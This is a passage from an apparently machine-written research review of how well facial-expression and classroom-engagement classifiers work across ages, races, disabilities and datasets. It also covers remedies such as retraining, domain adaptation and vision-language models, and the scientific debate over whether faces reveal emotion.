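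The audit also doesn't show how much of the problem is due to age. The five classifiers average 59% on both CAFE and AffectNet. These equal averages don't rule out an effect of age, because CAFE's laboratory photographs might otherwise be easier to classify than AffectNet's internet images, which have noisy labels. The two sets differ in too many ways to measure that effect, and Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't isolate it.

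On videos of children's spontaneous reactions, the classifiers were about as accurate as guessing. In one collection, they chose the correct emotion out of six for 30% to 42% of clips, while always answering "happy" would have been correct for 34%. In another, the average ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.62, and happiness was the only state that the classifiers detected appreciably better than chance. Accuracy may have been low because the children moved and talked, most frames showed neutral or changing faces, and each label described a whole clip. Adults' spontaneous expressions are also hard to classify, so these results don't show that the classifiers did poorly because the people in the videos were children.

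The audit does compare children with adults for estimates of valence. EmoNet's concordance correlation was 0.68 on AffectNet's validation images, 0.21 on videos of adults from another project and 0.22 on videos of children. The drop was about as large for adults as for children, so the change of data was enough to cause all of it.

### Open mouths, race and gaze

The largest gap in the audit was between open and closed mouths. Averaged over the five classifiers, accuracy on CAFE was 46% for children with open mouths and 69% for those with closed mouths. Part of this difference is because "surprise" appears in only one of the two groups. When Hallmen and colleagues compared only the six expressions found in both groups, and gave each equal weight, the gap was 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

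When the classifiers got an open-mouthed face wrong, they called it "surprise" 65% of the time. This happened more often the further the jaw dropped. The researchers sorted the photographs into three groups by LibreFace's estimate of the jaw drop (AU26). On average, 7% of the classifiers answered "surprise" in the lowest group, 21% in the middle group and 51% in the highest. Such a classifier could therefore easily label a child who is talking, laughing or yawning as surprised. The test included only children, but adults' open mouths may cause the same error.

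Accuracy was almost the same for Black and White children (60% and 61%). The published p-value of 0.88 implies a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so a large gap in overall accuracy is unlikely in this collection. Accuracy also did not clearly differ by gender or between most ages. Averted gaze lowered accuracy by 6 points in a set of older children.

South Asian children had the lowest accuracy of any racial group, at 53%, but there were only 10 of them. The p-value was 0.02, and Hallmen and colleagues call the result exploratory. CAFE has five racial groups, and singling out the lowest makes a small p-value more likely by chance. A simple correction for this would raise the p-value to about 0.10. All five classifiers did worse on these children than their own average, but they were all tested on the same 10 faces, which weakens this as confirmation.

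Hallmen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were trained on too few South Asian faces. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) used software to estimate the age, sex and race of people in AffectNet and three other large expression collections. The results fit that suggestion, with an estimated 59% of the faces White, 8% Black and 2% Indian. But the child audit found no gap between White and Black faces, even though White faces were about seven times as common in these collections, so a group's share of the training data is not enough to predict accuracy.

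### Retraining only the last layer

A network's earlier layers compute features, and its final layer uses them to classify expressions. Poor accuracy could mean that the features don't capture children's expressions, or that the final layer puts the boundaries between expressions in the wrong place. To find out which, Hallmen and colleagues froze the earlier layers, trained a new final layer on 108 CAFE children, and tested it on 46 others.

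Accuracy rose to between 75% and 91%. The features therefore contained much of the information needed to tell the expressions apart, but the original boundaries separated them poorly.

The researchers then trained a final layer on AffectNet and child photographs together, giving each child photograph ten times the weight. Accuracy was 21 to 27 points higher on CAFE, and 13 to 28 points higher on the NIMH-ChEFS set of portraits, than with a layer trained only on AffectNet. Accuracy on AffectNet itself fell by at most 1.5 points. On CAFE, most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children, with about eight photographs each. EmotiEffLib's accuracy on open-mouthed faces rose from 49% to 85%, and the share it wrongly labelled "surprise" fell from 38% to 7%.

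But the correction didn't reliably carry over to other datasets of children. When the researchers trained the final layer on three of the children's datasets and tested it on the fourth, accuracy rose by an average of 5 points for DDAMFN++ and 4 for OpenFace 3.0. It barely changed for EmotiEffLib and fell for the other two, including a drop of 18 points for LibreFace on NIMH-ChEFS.

The new layers probably learned mostly how CAFE's children posed and how they were photographed. If the original problem were simply that children's faces differ from adults', a correction learned from three groups of children should have helped with a fourth. The very high scores also fit this explanation, because untrained adults identify only 66% of CAFE's expressions. A school that wanted to use this method would need labelled photographs of its own students, taken with its own cameras.

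### Older adults

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, compared three age groups on studio photographs. They trained three kinds of network on AffectNet and tested them on frontal faces from several collections, with 114 photographs of people aged 60 or over for each expression. The scores are macro-F1 without "surprise", which the photographs of older people lacked:

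| Network | Under 18 | 18 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ConvNeXt, weighted by age | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Without the age weighting, the networks were 7 to 10 points less accurate for older adults than for younger adults, and 5 to 8 points less accurate for children. The difference was largest for neutral faces. All three networks often labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry, probably because wrinkles and folds resemble the creases of a frown. They made the opposite error with children, labelling sad and angry faces as neutral.

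Only some expressions became harder to classify with age. The networks confused fear with surprise less often in older people, so they recognised fear better in that group. For anger, disgust and happiness, the scores differed by less than 0.1 between age groups.

All the photographs of people over 60 came from one collection, FACES, so the gap could partly reflect how its makers took the pictures. An older test, reported by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Kim and colleagues (2021) ran four commercial systems on FACES alone, and the systems were most accurate for the youngest people and least accurate for the oldest. The problems were worst for angry and neutral faces.

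The last row of the table shows the effect of giving rare groups more weight in training. Each image's weight is N_min / N, where N is the number of training images with the same expression and age group, and N_min is the number in the smallest such group. The weighting cut ConvNeXt's accuracy gap between older and younger adults from 9 points to 4, mostly because the model classified more neutral faces correctly, but it lowered accuracy for children by about 1 point. AffectNet doesn't record people's ages, so the researchers estimated them with software, which was accurate enough for this purpose.

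Hosseini and colleagues estimate that only 1% of the people in the large expression collections are over 54, and even fewer are under 16. These figures may be too low if the software that estimated people's ages places them too close to middle age. About 11% of men's faces in the collections show anger, compared with 4% of women's. A classifier that learned this pattern could be biased towards labelling a man's ambiguous expression "angry".

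Choosing the most accurate network doesn't necessarily minimise bias across demographic groups. Of the seven networks Hosseini and colleagues compared, POSTER was the most accurate, but ResNet and XceptionNet were the least biased.

### Autism and facial paralysis

Ji and colleagues had experts code the facial movements (action units) of 66 autistic children and 32 other children in about 130,000 video frames. Action-unit detectors trained on adults did much worse on these frames than detectors trained on the same set of children, but even the best detector trained on the children reached an average F1 of only 0.52. Autistic children also used more varied combinations of facial movements for the same emotion than the other children did.

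This comparison doesn't show how much of the problem is due to autism. The adult-trained detectors were tested on younger faces, in a new setting and with new coders, all at the same time, and the recalibration results suggest that training any model on a collection gives it a large advantage on that collection. To isolate the effect of autism, researchers would have to compare one detector's accuracy on autistic and non-autistic children of the same age in the same recordings.

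A low score can also lead researchers to blame the person instead of the software. *Classification of Abnormal Hand Movement for Aiding in Autism Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which software scored expressions that people made on request. The software rated autistic people's expressions "correct" less often, and the paper interprets this as a sign that autistic people had more difficulty making the expressions. But if developers trained the software mostly on non-autistic faces, "correct" means similar to a non-autistic person's expression.

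A simple adjustment is unlikely to remove the difference. *Mismatching Expressions* reports that autistic people's facial movements were stronger than other people's, weaker, or no different, depending on the part of the face and the emotion. Lowering a classifier's threshold for all autistic people would therefore correct some errors and add others.

Software can be good at detecting a single, clear facial movement. Dotzer, Kachel and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of smile events using automated facial expression recognition*, tested a smile detector on nine children being assessed for autism. It detected smiles in 27 of the 28 clips that contained them, and wrongly in 2 of the 51 others. However, the researchers had chosen clips with clear expressions and uncovered faces, and only one of the nine children later received an autism diagnosis. The result shows that smile detection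 can work during an autism assessment, but it doesn't show that the software can recognise autistic children's emotions.

Attention classifiers could often wrongly flag people with ADHD as off task if they fidget while concentrating. In the classroom study by Bosch and colleagues, body movement was the best single sign that a student was off task. This is a prediction from how the classifiers work rather than a measured result.

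Classifiers have some of their lowest scores on people with facial paralysis. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes a test with 45 patients, in which a classifier choosing among six expressions was right 24% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. After training on photographs of people with facial paralysis, it was right 67% of the time, but it was still less accurate for severe paralysis (62%) than for moderate (66%) or mild (72%).

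Commercial software may miss changes that matter to people with facial palsy. Müller, Zeier and colleagues used FaceReader to assess 11 patients before and after botulinum toxin injections (*Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, 2025). The patients' faces became more symmetrical and they reported better social well-being, but FaceReader's emotion scores didn't change significantly. A study this small could easily have missed a modest change. The injections also weaken some facial movements, which can lower the scores. Researchers have so far validated FaceReader in facial palsy only for neutral and happy faces.

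### Cultural groups and head coverings

Mehdizadeh, Barakati and Fraij (2026), in *AI-Based Classroom Engagement Monitoring*, filmed engineering students at two private institutions in Kuwait. A model trained only on AffectNet was 67% accurate on students from these classes. After further training on other students from the same classes, it was 87% accurate.

The researchers attribute the low first score to ethnic, cultural and contextual differences, but their design can't separate these. AffectNet contains internet photographs labelled with emotions, whereas the Kuwaiti data contains classroom recordings with labels such as "tired" and "talking". A model trained on AffectNet might have lost as much accuracy in an American classroom, but the study used a subset of AffectNet for comparison instead of American classroom recordings.

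The paper says that head coverings "modestly influenced" the results but does not report accuracy separately for students who wore them. The best direct evidence is still the test by Autischer and colleagues, in which imitation headscarves hardly lowered accuracy. Real headscarves might lower it more.

### Smiles that classifiers label as negative

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* looks at the kinds of errors classifiers make. The researchers ran one model trained on AffectNet and one trained on RAF-DB on FairFace, a large set of photographs in which observers had labelled each person's race. They sampled 2,650 of the results, balancing race and predicted emotion as far as possible. They then checked how many of the people whom the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were in fact smiling or had a neutral face:

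| Race, as labelled by observers | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% |
| Black | 33% | 51% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% |
| Middle Eastern | no significant difference from White | 51% |

For neutral faces, every group differed significantly from White people. For smiles, the differences for Latino and Middle Eastern people were not significant.

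These figures show how often a negative label was wrong, but not how often a smiling person received one. How often a negative label is wrong depends partly on how many people in the group looked unhappy. Suppose a classifier labels 5% of smiling faces and 80% of unhappy faces as negative in every group. If 10% of a group look unhappy and the rest are smiling, 36% of its negative labels go to smiling people. If only 5% look unhappy, the share is 54%. So if unhappy faces were more common among the White people in FairFace, the differences in the table could arise even with the same error rates for every group. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the share of smiling faces in each group that were labelled negative.

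Earlier work raised similar concerns with less data. Rhue (2018) tested commercial emotion services on a small set of faces with only two race labels. Xu and colleagues (2020) examined one model and reported gaps in accuracy by gender and race. The 2025 audit distinguishes seven groups, so it can detect differences that a comparison of two groups would miss.

The audit also checked a sample of about 380 images from each training collection. It classed 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample as posed, though both collections are described as showing faces "in the wild". These shares are approximate because the researchers had to infer posing from indirect signs. Only 4% of the sampled people had the darkest skin tones, too few to test whether annotators had labelled their expressions differently.

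### Why equal accuracy can be unfair

Research on how people judge faces gives reason to suspect such differences. The 2025 audit cites research in which people were more likely to see Black children than White children as angry. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* reports that others attribute negative emotions to people with facial paralysis even when they smile. Ji and colleagues warn that the untrained judges who rated how unusual children's expressions looked may have reacted to the autistic children's general appearance.

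If labels contain such a bias, a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat one of them worse. Suppose a test has 100 photographs from each of two groups, and in each group 80 people are calm and 20 are angry. The annotators label everyone in group A correctly, but they label 20 of the calm people in group B as angry. One classifier reproduces the labels perfectly, and another recognises the true state perfectly:

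| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the label-copying classifier, scored against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Calm people it calls angry | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Accuracy of the truly correct classifier, scored against the labels | 100% | 80% |
| Calm people it calls angry | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

An auditor who compared only accuracy against the annotators' labels would approve the classifier that wrongly classifies a quarter of group B's calm people as angry and reject the one that makes no mistakes. Adding more photographs of group B with the same kind of labels or retraining the final layer would not help, because the classifier would still learn the annotators' mistake.

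To detect this bias, an auditor needs labels that don't depend on how observers see each group. For posed expressions, the label can be the expression each person was told to make. The equal accuracy for Black and White children is fairly reassuring because CAFE's children were imitating set expressions. But CAFE's labels also depended partly on adults' judgements. A classifier can also be equally accurate for two groups while making different errors, such as mistaking one group's neutral faces for happy and the other's for angry.

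## Can retraining, personal calibration or vision-language models close the gap?

These methods can close part of the gap for facial expressions. In one favourable test, a method that uses no images from the new setting recovered about half of the accuracy lost on new datasets. The results for attention are much weaker. General vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, did little better than guessing when asked how engaged each student was in a single webcam frame.

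The remedies differ in what they need from the new setting:

| Remedy | What it needs from the new setting |
|---|---|
| Training on several datasets at once | Nothing |
| Building on general image features | Nothing |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled images, before use |
| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled images, as they arrive during use |
| Personal calibration | A recording of each user, sometimes with labels |
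| Retraining for a site | Labelled images from that site |
| Vision-language model | A prompt, and some labelled examples to choose it with |

Labels from the site itself usually help most, but they may help only at that site. Hallmen and colleagues trained new final layers on children's photographs, and those layers didn't reliably help on other datasets of children.

### Using no data from the new setting

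The simplest remedy is to pool datasets. This helped a lot in the twelve-dataset test by Suresh and colleagues, but training on AffectNet alone worked almost as well, so the gain probably came from the added images.

Another approach starts with a network already trained on a huge number of varied images. *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, to turn each face into a list of general features. A smaller network then learns to give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, so that the classifier relies on the features relevant to expressions. CLIP's features stay fixed throughout, so training can't tailor them to the quirks of one dataset.

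These are the accuracies after training on RAF-DB. The last column shows the same method trained on the collection used for the test:

| Tested on | Ordinary network | CLIP-based method | CLIP-based method, trained on the test's own collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 88.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| FERPlus | 58.1% | 73.2% | 89.5% |
| AffectNet | 43.3% | 45.9% | 64.9% |
| SFEW 2.0 | 42.8% | 52.9% | 53.8% |
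| MMA | 42.6% | 56.8% | 66.0% |
| Average without RAF-DB | 46.7% | 57.2% | 68.5% |

The method gains 10.5 points on the four unseen datasets, about half of the 21.9-point gap between the first and last columns. It gains only 0.3 points on RAF-DB, so testing only on that familiar benchmark would not have shown the improvement.

The gain depends heavily on the network. These figures are for ResNet-18, a fairly small one. With the larger ResNet-50, the gain on unseen datasets was 3.7 points, because the ordinary version already averaged 54.1%. With MobileNet, it was 1.9 points. Adding the CLIP features to ResNet-18's own features without the learned weights also helped little, giving an average of 47.5%.

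Medicharla and Yilmaz (2025) built *MotivNet* from Sapiens, a Meta model pretrained on about 300 million images of people. They fine-tuned it on 26,621 AffectNet faces, divided equally among seven expressions. MotivNet scored 58.6% on JAFFE, 80.0% on CK+, another laboratory collection, and 53.9% on FER-2013. On FER-2013, three older methods trained on several collections scored between 55.5% and 59.0%, and the best model trained on FER-2013 scored 82.5%. Starting from a very large general model therefore did not remove the loss of accuracy on new datasets. The paper also reports 62.5% on AffectNet, but MotivNet was trained on that dataset.

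### Adding unlabelled images

A school or company can often collect video from its own cameras much more easily than it can label the footage. Domain adaptation trains on these unlabelled images as well as the labelled training set. One version trains a second network to identify which set an image came from, and trains the main network to produce features that make this hard. Other versions match the features' averages across the two sets, or the way the features vary together.

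Ghaedi, BabaAhmadi and colleagues (2025) combined all three in *Graph-Attention Network with Adversarial Domain Alignment for Robust Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*. They used labelled images from RAF-DB and unlabelled images from five other collections, and report an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 68.3% for the earlier method AGLRLS.

The new method's whole advantage comes from its score of 98.0% on FER-2013. Without that dataset, it averages 68.5% and AGLRLS averages 70.2%. No other method in the comparison exceeds 61.8% on FER-2013, and even a model trained on the dataset's own labels scores only 82.5%. The paper also reports ROC-AUCs above 0.999 on datasets where the classifier labelled little more than half the faces correctly, which is hard to believe.

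It isn't clear that unlabelled images help more than better starting features. An adaptation method called AGRA scored 51.2% on SFEW 2.0 with ResNet-18. The CLIP-based method scored 52.9% with the same network without training on any images from SFEW 2.0, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

Matching features can even make a classifier less accurate when an expression is more common in one setting than in another. For example, a classifier might be perfect on its training collection, where 40% of faces are happy, and then be used at a site where only 10% are. If adaptation gives the features the same distribution in both places, the classifier will label 40% of the new faces happy, so at least 30% of its labels will be wrong. This is a realistic risk for webcam products because people at laptops look neutral much more often than people in internet photographs.

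Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier while it is in use, without going back to the training data. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, found that it improved performance on other datasets by up to 11.34%. The best method depended on how the new data differed:

- When the new images were clean, methods that make the classifier's answers more confident did best.
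- When the two datasets were very different, it was better to adjust the typical pattern of features for each expression.
- When the new data were noisier than the training data, methods that align the features gave the largest gains.

A developer without labels from the new setting may not know which of these cases applies. Greater confidence cannot show whether the classifier's answers are right. A classifier could raise its estimate that a frowning reader is angry from 60% to 90% without any new evidence.

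### Calibrating to one person

In one test in *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025), an unadapted classifier averaged 65% accuracy across ten new people, ranging from 46% to 83% per person.

Labelled examples from each user would help, but people can't easily produce real pain or confusion on request. Some methods therefore need only a recording of the person's neutral face. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* uses this recording to convert the person's features into ones that resemble the training data. *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data* (2025) tests the same kind of calibration on videos of people in pain, training on 77 people and adapting separately to each of ten others.

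*Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) presents a method that selects the people in the training data who are most relevant to the new user and adapts from them step by step. The method improved results for all ten new people in one pain dataset and all five in another. It also beat competing methods when the people in the training data came from a different dataset.

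A recording of a user's neutral face can correct for how that face looks at rest. Suppose software scores how far the brow is lowered and treats anything above 1 as a sign of anger. If a user's relaxed brow scores 1.5, the software will label their resting face as angry unless it subtracts that value. This correction could help with older people's neutral faces, which classifiers often label as sad or angry.

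The same neutral-face recording is much less useful for classifying attention. Engaged students in the physics-game study mostly had neutral faces, so a record of a student's neutral face doesn't help identify when that student is engaged. The German classroom study used 60 seconds of labelled video per student, which is closer to what an engagement classifier needs, but an expert had to label the video, and only the users themselves could label mind wandering.

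### Vision-language models on photographs of faces

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built FERBench from 11,072 test images in four public collections. They gave 20 vision-language models the same prompt, with a list of expressions to choose from. The table shows some of the results, with UniFER-7B, a model that they trained themselves, in the last row:

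| Model | RAF-DB | FERPlus | AffectNet | SFEW 2.0 | Overall accuracy | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 68% | 48% | 47% | 61.6% | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 78% | 71% | 41% | 48% | 61.2% | 0.44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74% | 67% | 46% | 48% | 60.6% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 58% | 51% | 44% | 57.2% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 35% | 13% | 18% | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 13% | 19% | 22.9% | 0.05 |
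| UniFER-7B | 89% | 76% | 49% | 53% | 68.8% | 0.55 |

The best general vision-language models score about as well as a specialised classifier does on a dataset it wasn't trained on. One such classifier, POSTER++, scored 75% on RAF-DB after training on AffectNet. The test images have been public for years, so some may have been in the general models' training data, which would make their scores too high. Larger models weren't reliably better. InternVL3 scored 60.6% with 8 billion parameters and 57.8% with 78 billion.

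GPT-4o scored only 12.7% on AffectNet and GPT-5 only 13.3%, because both mostly answered "neutral". The test images are spread evenly over eight expressions, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 12.5%.

Blur alone is unlikely to explain this, although Zhang and colleagues say the images were too blurry for the two models to extract enough information. Most of the other models recognised happiness well in the same images, with F1 scores above 0.7, while GPT-5 scored 0.16 and GPT-4o 0.01.

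Limits set by the provider could be another explanation. In a study of students' faces, GPT-4o refused about 98% of requests that asked it to describe a student before rating their engagement, and the researchers' software recorded each refusal as "engaged". If the FERBench software recorded refusals as "neutral", that would produce the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. However, their paper doesn't mention refusals, and the two models may have answered "neutral" themselves. The raw answers would show which happened. Without them, the 23% is poor evidence of how well GPT-5 can recognise expressions.

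Further training helps, but mostly on the datasets used for it. Zhang and colleagues trained UniFER-7B on 359,189 public images, which probably include the training images from the four datasets used to test it. The training raised accuracy by 26 points on RAF-DB but by only 8 on SFEW 2.0. They don't report testing the model on a dataset left out of training.

*TAG* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to base its answers on action units, does separate the two effects. Extra training on FERPlus added 10.5 points on FERPlus but only 0.5 points each on RAF-DB and AffectNet. Extra training on RAF-DB added 3.8 points on RAF-DB, 1.3 on FERPlus and 1.5 on AffectNet. Even the small gains on the other datasets may not show improvement on unseen data, because the starting model was a "unified" one that had probably already been trained on all three.

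*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on the emotions that video scenes evoke in viewers, as well as those that people in the videos express. On the perception questions about evoked emotion, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 55%, compared with 40% for guessing. GPT-5.4 was also used to help generate the labels, which may have favoured it. Judging whether a scene is frightening is a different task from reading a face, so these scores don't show how a newer model would do on FERBench.

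### Vision-language models on engagement and attention

*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) is the study in which GPT-4o refused so often. It tested five models, none of them recent, on one frame from each of 300 DAiSEE webcam clips and on 1,168 photographs of whole classrooms. None of the models had been trained on these datasets.

On the webcam frames, the highest accuracy was 39.0%, compared with 35.3% for always answering "engaged". With 300 clips, a difference that small could be due to chance. Weighted kappa never exceeded about 0.10. A single frame leaves out movement, so a model given the whole clip might do better.

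In an analysis of CLIP's features, the frames fell into groups by student and by how the picture looked, and every group contained all four engagement levels. This may be one reason for the failure. General features can therefore help with expressions and still be a poor starting point for engagement.

The models did much better on the classroom photographs. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 67.9% and a kappa of 0.58, and CLIP had 67.3% and 0.60. Always choosing the most common level would have given an accuracy of 54.5%. But the labels came from a rule that scored each student's visible behaviour, from 0 for using a phone or bowing the head to 3 for raising a hand, and then averaged the scores. GPT-4o's best prompt named these behaviours for each level, so the model was largely applying a rule given in the prompt. But CLIP did best with descriptions of mood and posture, so access to the rule can't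 explain all of the success.

Vision-language models can have trouble telling even visible actions apart. In *Context Matters* (2026), a video-language model with no training on the task correctly named the student's action in only 52.1% of 46 classroom clips. According to the paper, such models struggle to distinguish actions like reading and writing.

Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the classroom photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 39% with a bare scale, 68% with examples of behaviour and 52% when it had to describe the class first. On the webcam frames, LLaVA's accuracy ranged from 5% to 39%. The best wording didn't carry over between datasets, since the style that made CLIP most accurate on webcam frames made it least accurate on classrooms. A school would therefore need its own labelled examples to choose a prompt. Goyal and colleagues also ran GPT-4o three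 times with some randomness, and it gave the same answer every time for only 68% of images.

Becquet, Lallé and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Detect Attention in Educational Videos*, tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could detect students' attention from 20-second segments of a chemistry video, with a red circle marking where a student was looking. The model saw no faces, and the gaze data came from a dedicated Tobii eye tracker rather than a webcam. After watching the video, 70 students rated how attentive they had been at set points in it, and these ratings served as the labels.

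The model's best macro recall, the average of its hit rates for attentive and inattentive segments, was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With 1,033 segments, the margin of error is about 0.04, so the result is compatible with guessing. Macro-F1 was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for earlier classifiers trained on the same dataset. Showing the model five examples of each kind of segment didn't help.

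Gaze data from a webcam would be less accurate, so this method would probably work less well with it. But a face might show drowsiness, which a red circle can't. We therefore can't infer from the study how well Gemini 3 would detect attention from webcam video.

Becquet and colleagues see promise in the model's written explanations, such as a comment that a student focused on the hazard symbols under discussion. But these explanations can sound convincing even when the ratings are close to chance. The explanations used to train UniFER-7B have a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them after receiving the correct label and a list of typical facial signs, so they justify an answer it had already been given.

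### Filtering the labels

Vedernikov and colleagues used a vision-language model to find unreliable labels rather than to replace the classifier. They had the model, InternVL2, answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each clip, covering gaze, expression, posture and distractions, and choose an engagement level. They marked a clip "accepted" if this level matched the existing label and "rejected" otherwise.

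On EngageNet, the filter accepted 485 of the 1,071 validation clips. A classifier called TCCT-Net matched 82.1% of the labels on accepted clips, 58.0% on rejected ones and 68.9% overall. Vedernikov and colleagues interpret the difference as sensitivity to noisy labels.

The same difference could arise even if every label were correct, because the filter can make the test easier by favouring easy clips. Suppose 60 of 100 clips are easy and 40 are hard. The filter's model is right about 80% of the easy clips and 30% of the hard ones, so it accepts 48 easy clips and 12 hard ones. A classifier that is right about 85% of easy clips and 45% of hard ones would then score 77% on the accepted clips and 57% on the rejected ones.

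Human ratings can help distinguish these explanations. If the filter removed wrong labels, people should agree with the labels on accepted clips more often than with those on rejected clips. Instead, the ten human raters matched 42.0% of the labels on accepted clips and 50.5% on rejected ones. They rated only 50 clips, so this difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the accepted labels were better.

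The results on PAFE, the Korean lecture recordings, are more worrying. TCCT-Net matched 95.9% of the labels on accepted clips and 17.5% on rejected ones. This is roughly what would happen if both models labelled nearly every clip "focused", because the filter would then accept the clips in which students reported being focused and reject most of the others. If the filter rejects a student's report of mind wandering because the student looks attentive, it removes the cases that make mind wandering hard to detect.

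A fairer test is to use the filter only in training and keep all the original labels in the test. Vedernikov and colleagues also did this, training first on the clips they trusted most, then adding the clips where the model and the label differed by one level and treating those labels as uncertain. On EngageNet, this raised accuracy for three of six sets of input features, by at most 1.21 points. The best overall result, 68.9%, came from ordinary training. Stopping after the first stage lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 5 points in the three cases they tested, so the doubtful clips contained useful information.

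Gains were larger on DREAMS, a dataset of self-rated engagement, where weighted F1 rose from 0.185 to 0.405 with head pose as the input. But the ordinary classifier scored exactly 0.185 with four different sets of features, as it would if it always predicted the same class. The gain may therefore have come more from fixing a failed training run than from correcting noisy labels.

### Which failures more data can repair

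Training on more varied images can help a classifier handle unfamiliar cameras, faces or head angles, as long as the images contain enough information to determine the correct label and the training labels are right. It can also correct a misplaced decision boundary, such as one that makes the classifier label open mouths as "surprise". Training on labels from a new site can adapt the classifier to that site's labelling rules.

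More images can't correct a mistake that annotators share, or recover a face that is outside the picture.

Nor can they reveal a state that leaves no visible trace. Suppose a share v of mind-wandering moments have a visible sign that never appears at other times, and the rest look exactly like attention. Even a perfect classifier would then have

ROC-AUC = v + (1 − v)/2 = 0.5 + v/2.

If v is 0.3, the limit is 0.65, however many videos the developer collects. The best webcam detectors in the transfer study by Bühler and colleagues scored 0.61 and 0.66, but they were trained on only a few thousand clips, so they may not have reached such a limit. Researchers could check by training detectors on data from a quarter, half and all of their participants, then testing each version on the same new people. More video is worth collecting if accuracy is still rising, but if it has levelled off, better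 labels or another source of information, such as the student's answers to questions about the text, would probably help more.

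## Do facial movements show what a person feels or attends to?

Facial movements carry some information about what a person feels, but usually not enough to identify the feeling from the face alone. A meta-analysis of six emotions found that people showed at least part of the expected expression in only about 23% of emotional episodes. Gaze is also an uncertain sign of attention, because people can look at a page without taking it in, and they often look away to think.

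### From feeling to face, and from face to feeling

A facial expression can be a poor sign of an emotion even if the emotion nearly always produces it. Suppose a webcam records 1,000 moments of a student at a laptop. The student is angry in 20 of them and scowls in 18 of those 20. But the student also scowls in 98 of the other 980 moments, while concentrating or squinting at small print. Only 18 of the 116 scowls, or 16%, come from anger.

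An expression can also be good evidence of an emotion even if it rarely accompanies that emotion. Suppose the student is amused in 200 of 1,000 moments, and laughs in 40 of those 200 and in 8 of the other 800. The student doesn't laugh in most of the amused moments, but 40 of the 48 laughs, or 83%, occur during amusement.

| | Scowling and anger | Laughing and amusement |
|---|---|---|
| Moments in which the student has the emotion | 20 | 200 |
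| Share of those moments with the expression | 90% | 20% |
| Share of other moments with the expression | 10% | 1% |
| Share of the expressions that come from the emotion | 16% | 83% |

Bayes' rule connects these numbers:

odds of the emotion, given the expression = odds beforehand × p(expression | emotion) / p(expression | no emotion).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is 9 for the scowl and 20 for the laugh. A ratio of 1 would mean that the expression carries no information. The scowl is a poor sign of anger mainly because anger is rare, so even a ratio of 9 raises the odds of anger only from 20:980 to 180:980.

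A webcam classifier estimates emotion from facial expressions. Most research on spontaneous expressions has instead measured how often an emotion produces the expression.

### The basic-emotion view and its critics

The psychologist Paul Ekman and his successors hold that a small set of emotions each evolved with a characteristic expression. The expression for anger is lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. Real expressions vary around this prototype. These researchers mostly attribute large departures to separate processes, such as "display rules", the social norms about which emotions to show or hide.

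Some of the classic evidence comes from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Ekman's team read them short stories and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were the person in each story. American students then watched videos of nine of the Fore and chose among six emotion words. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would give 17%.

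These faces were posed, so they show what people believe an emotion looks like. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) notes that most of the evidence for universal expressions has this limitation.

The best-known critique is by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They ask what would justify inferring an emotion from a face, and set four criteria:

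- Reliability means that people make the expression when they have the emotion. A rate of 70% to 90% counts as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.
- Specificity means that people rarely make the expression otherwise, whether because of another emotion or for a reason such as confusion or indigestion.
- Generalisability means that the first two hold across studies, situations and populations, including small, remote societies.
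- Validity means that independent evidence shows the person really has the emotion.

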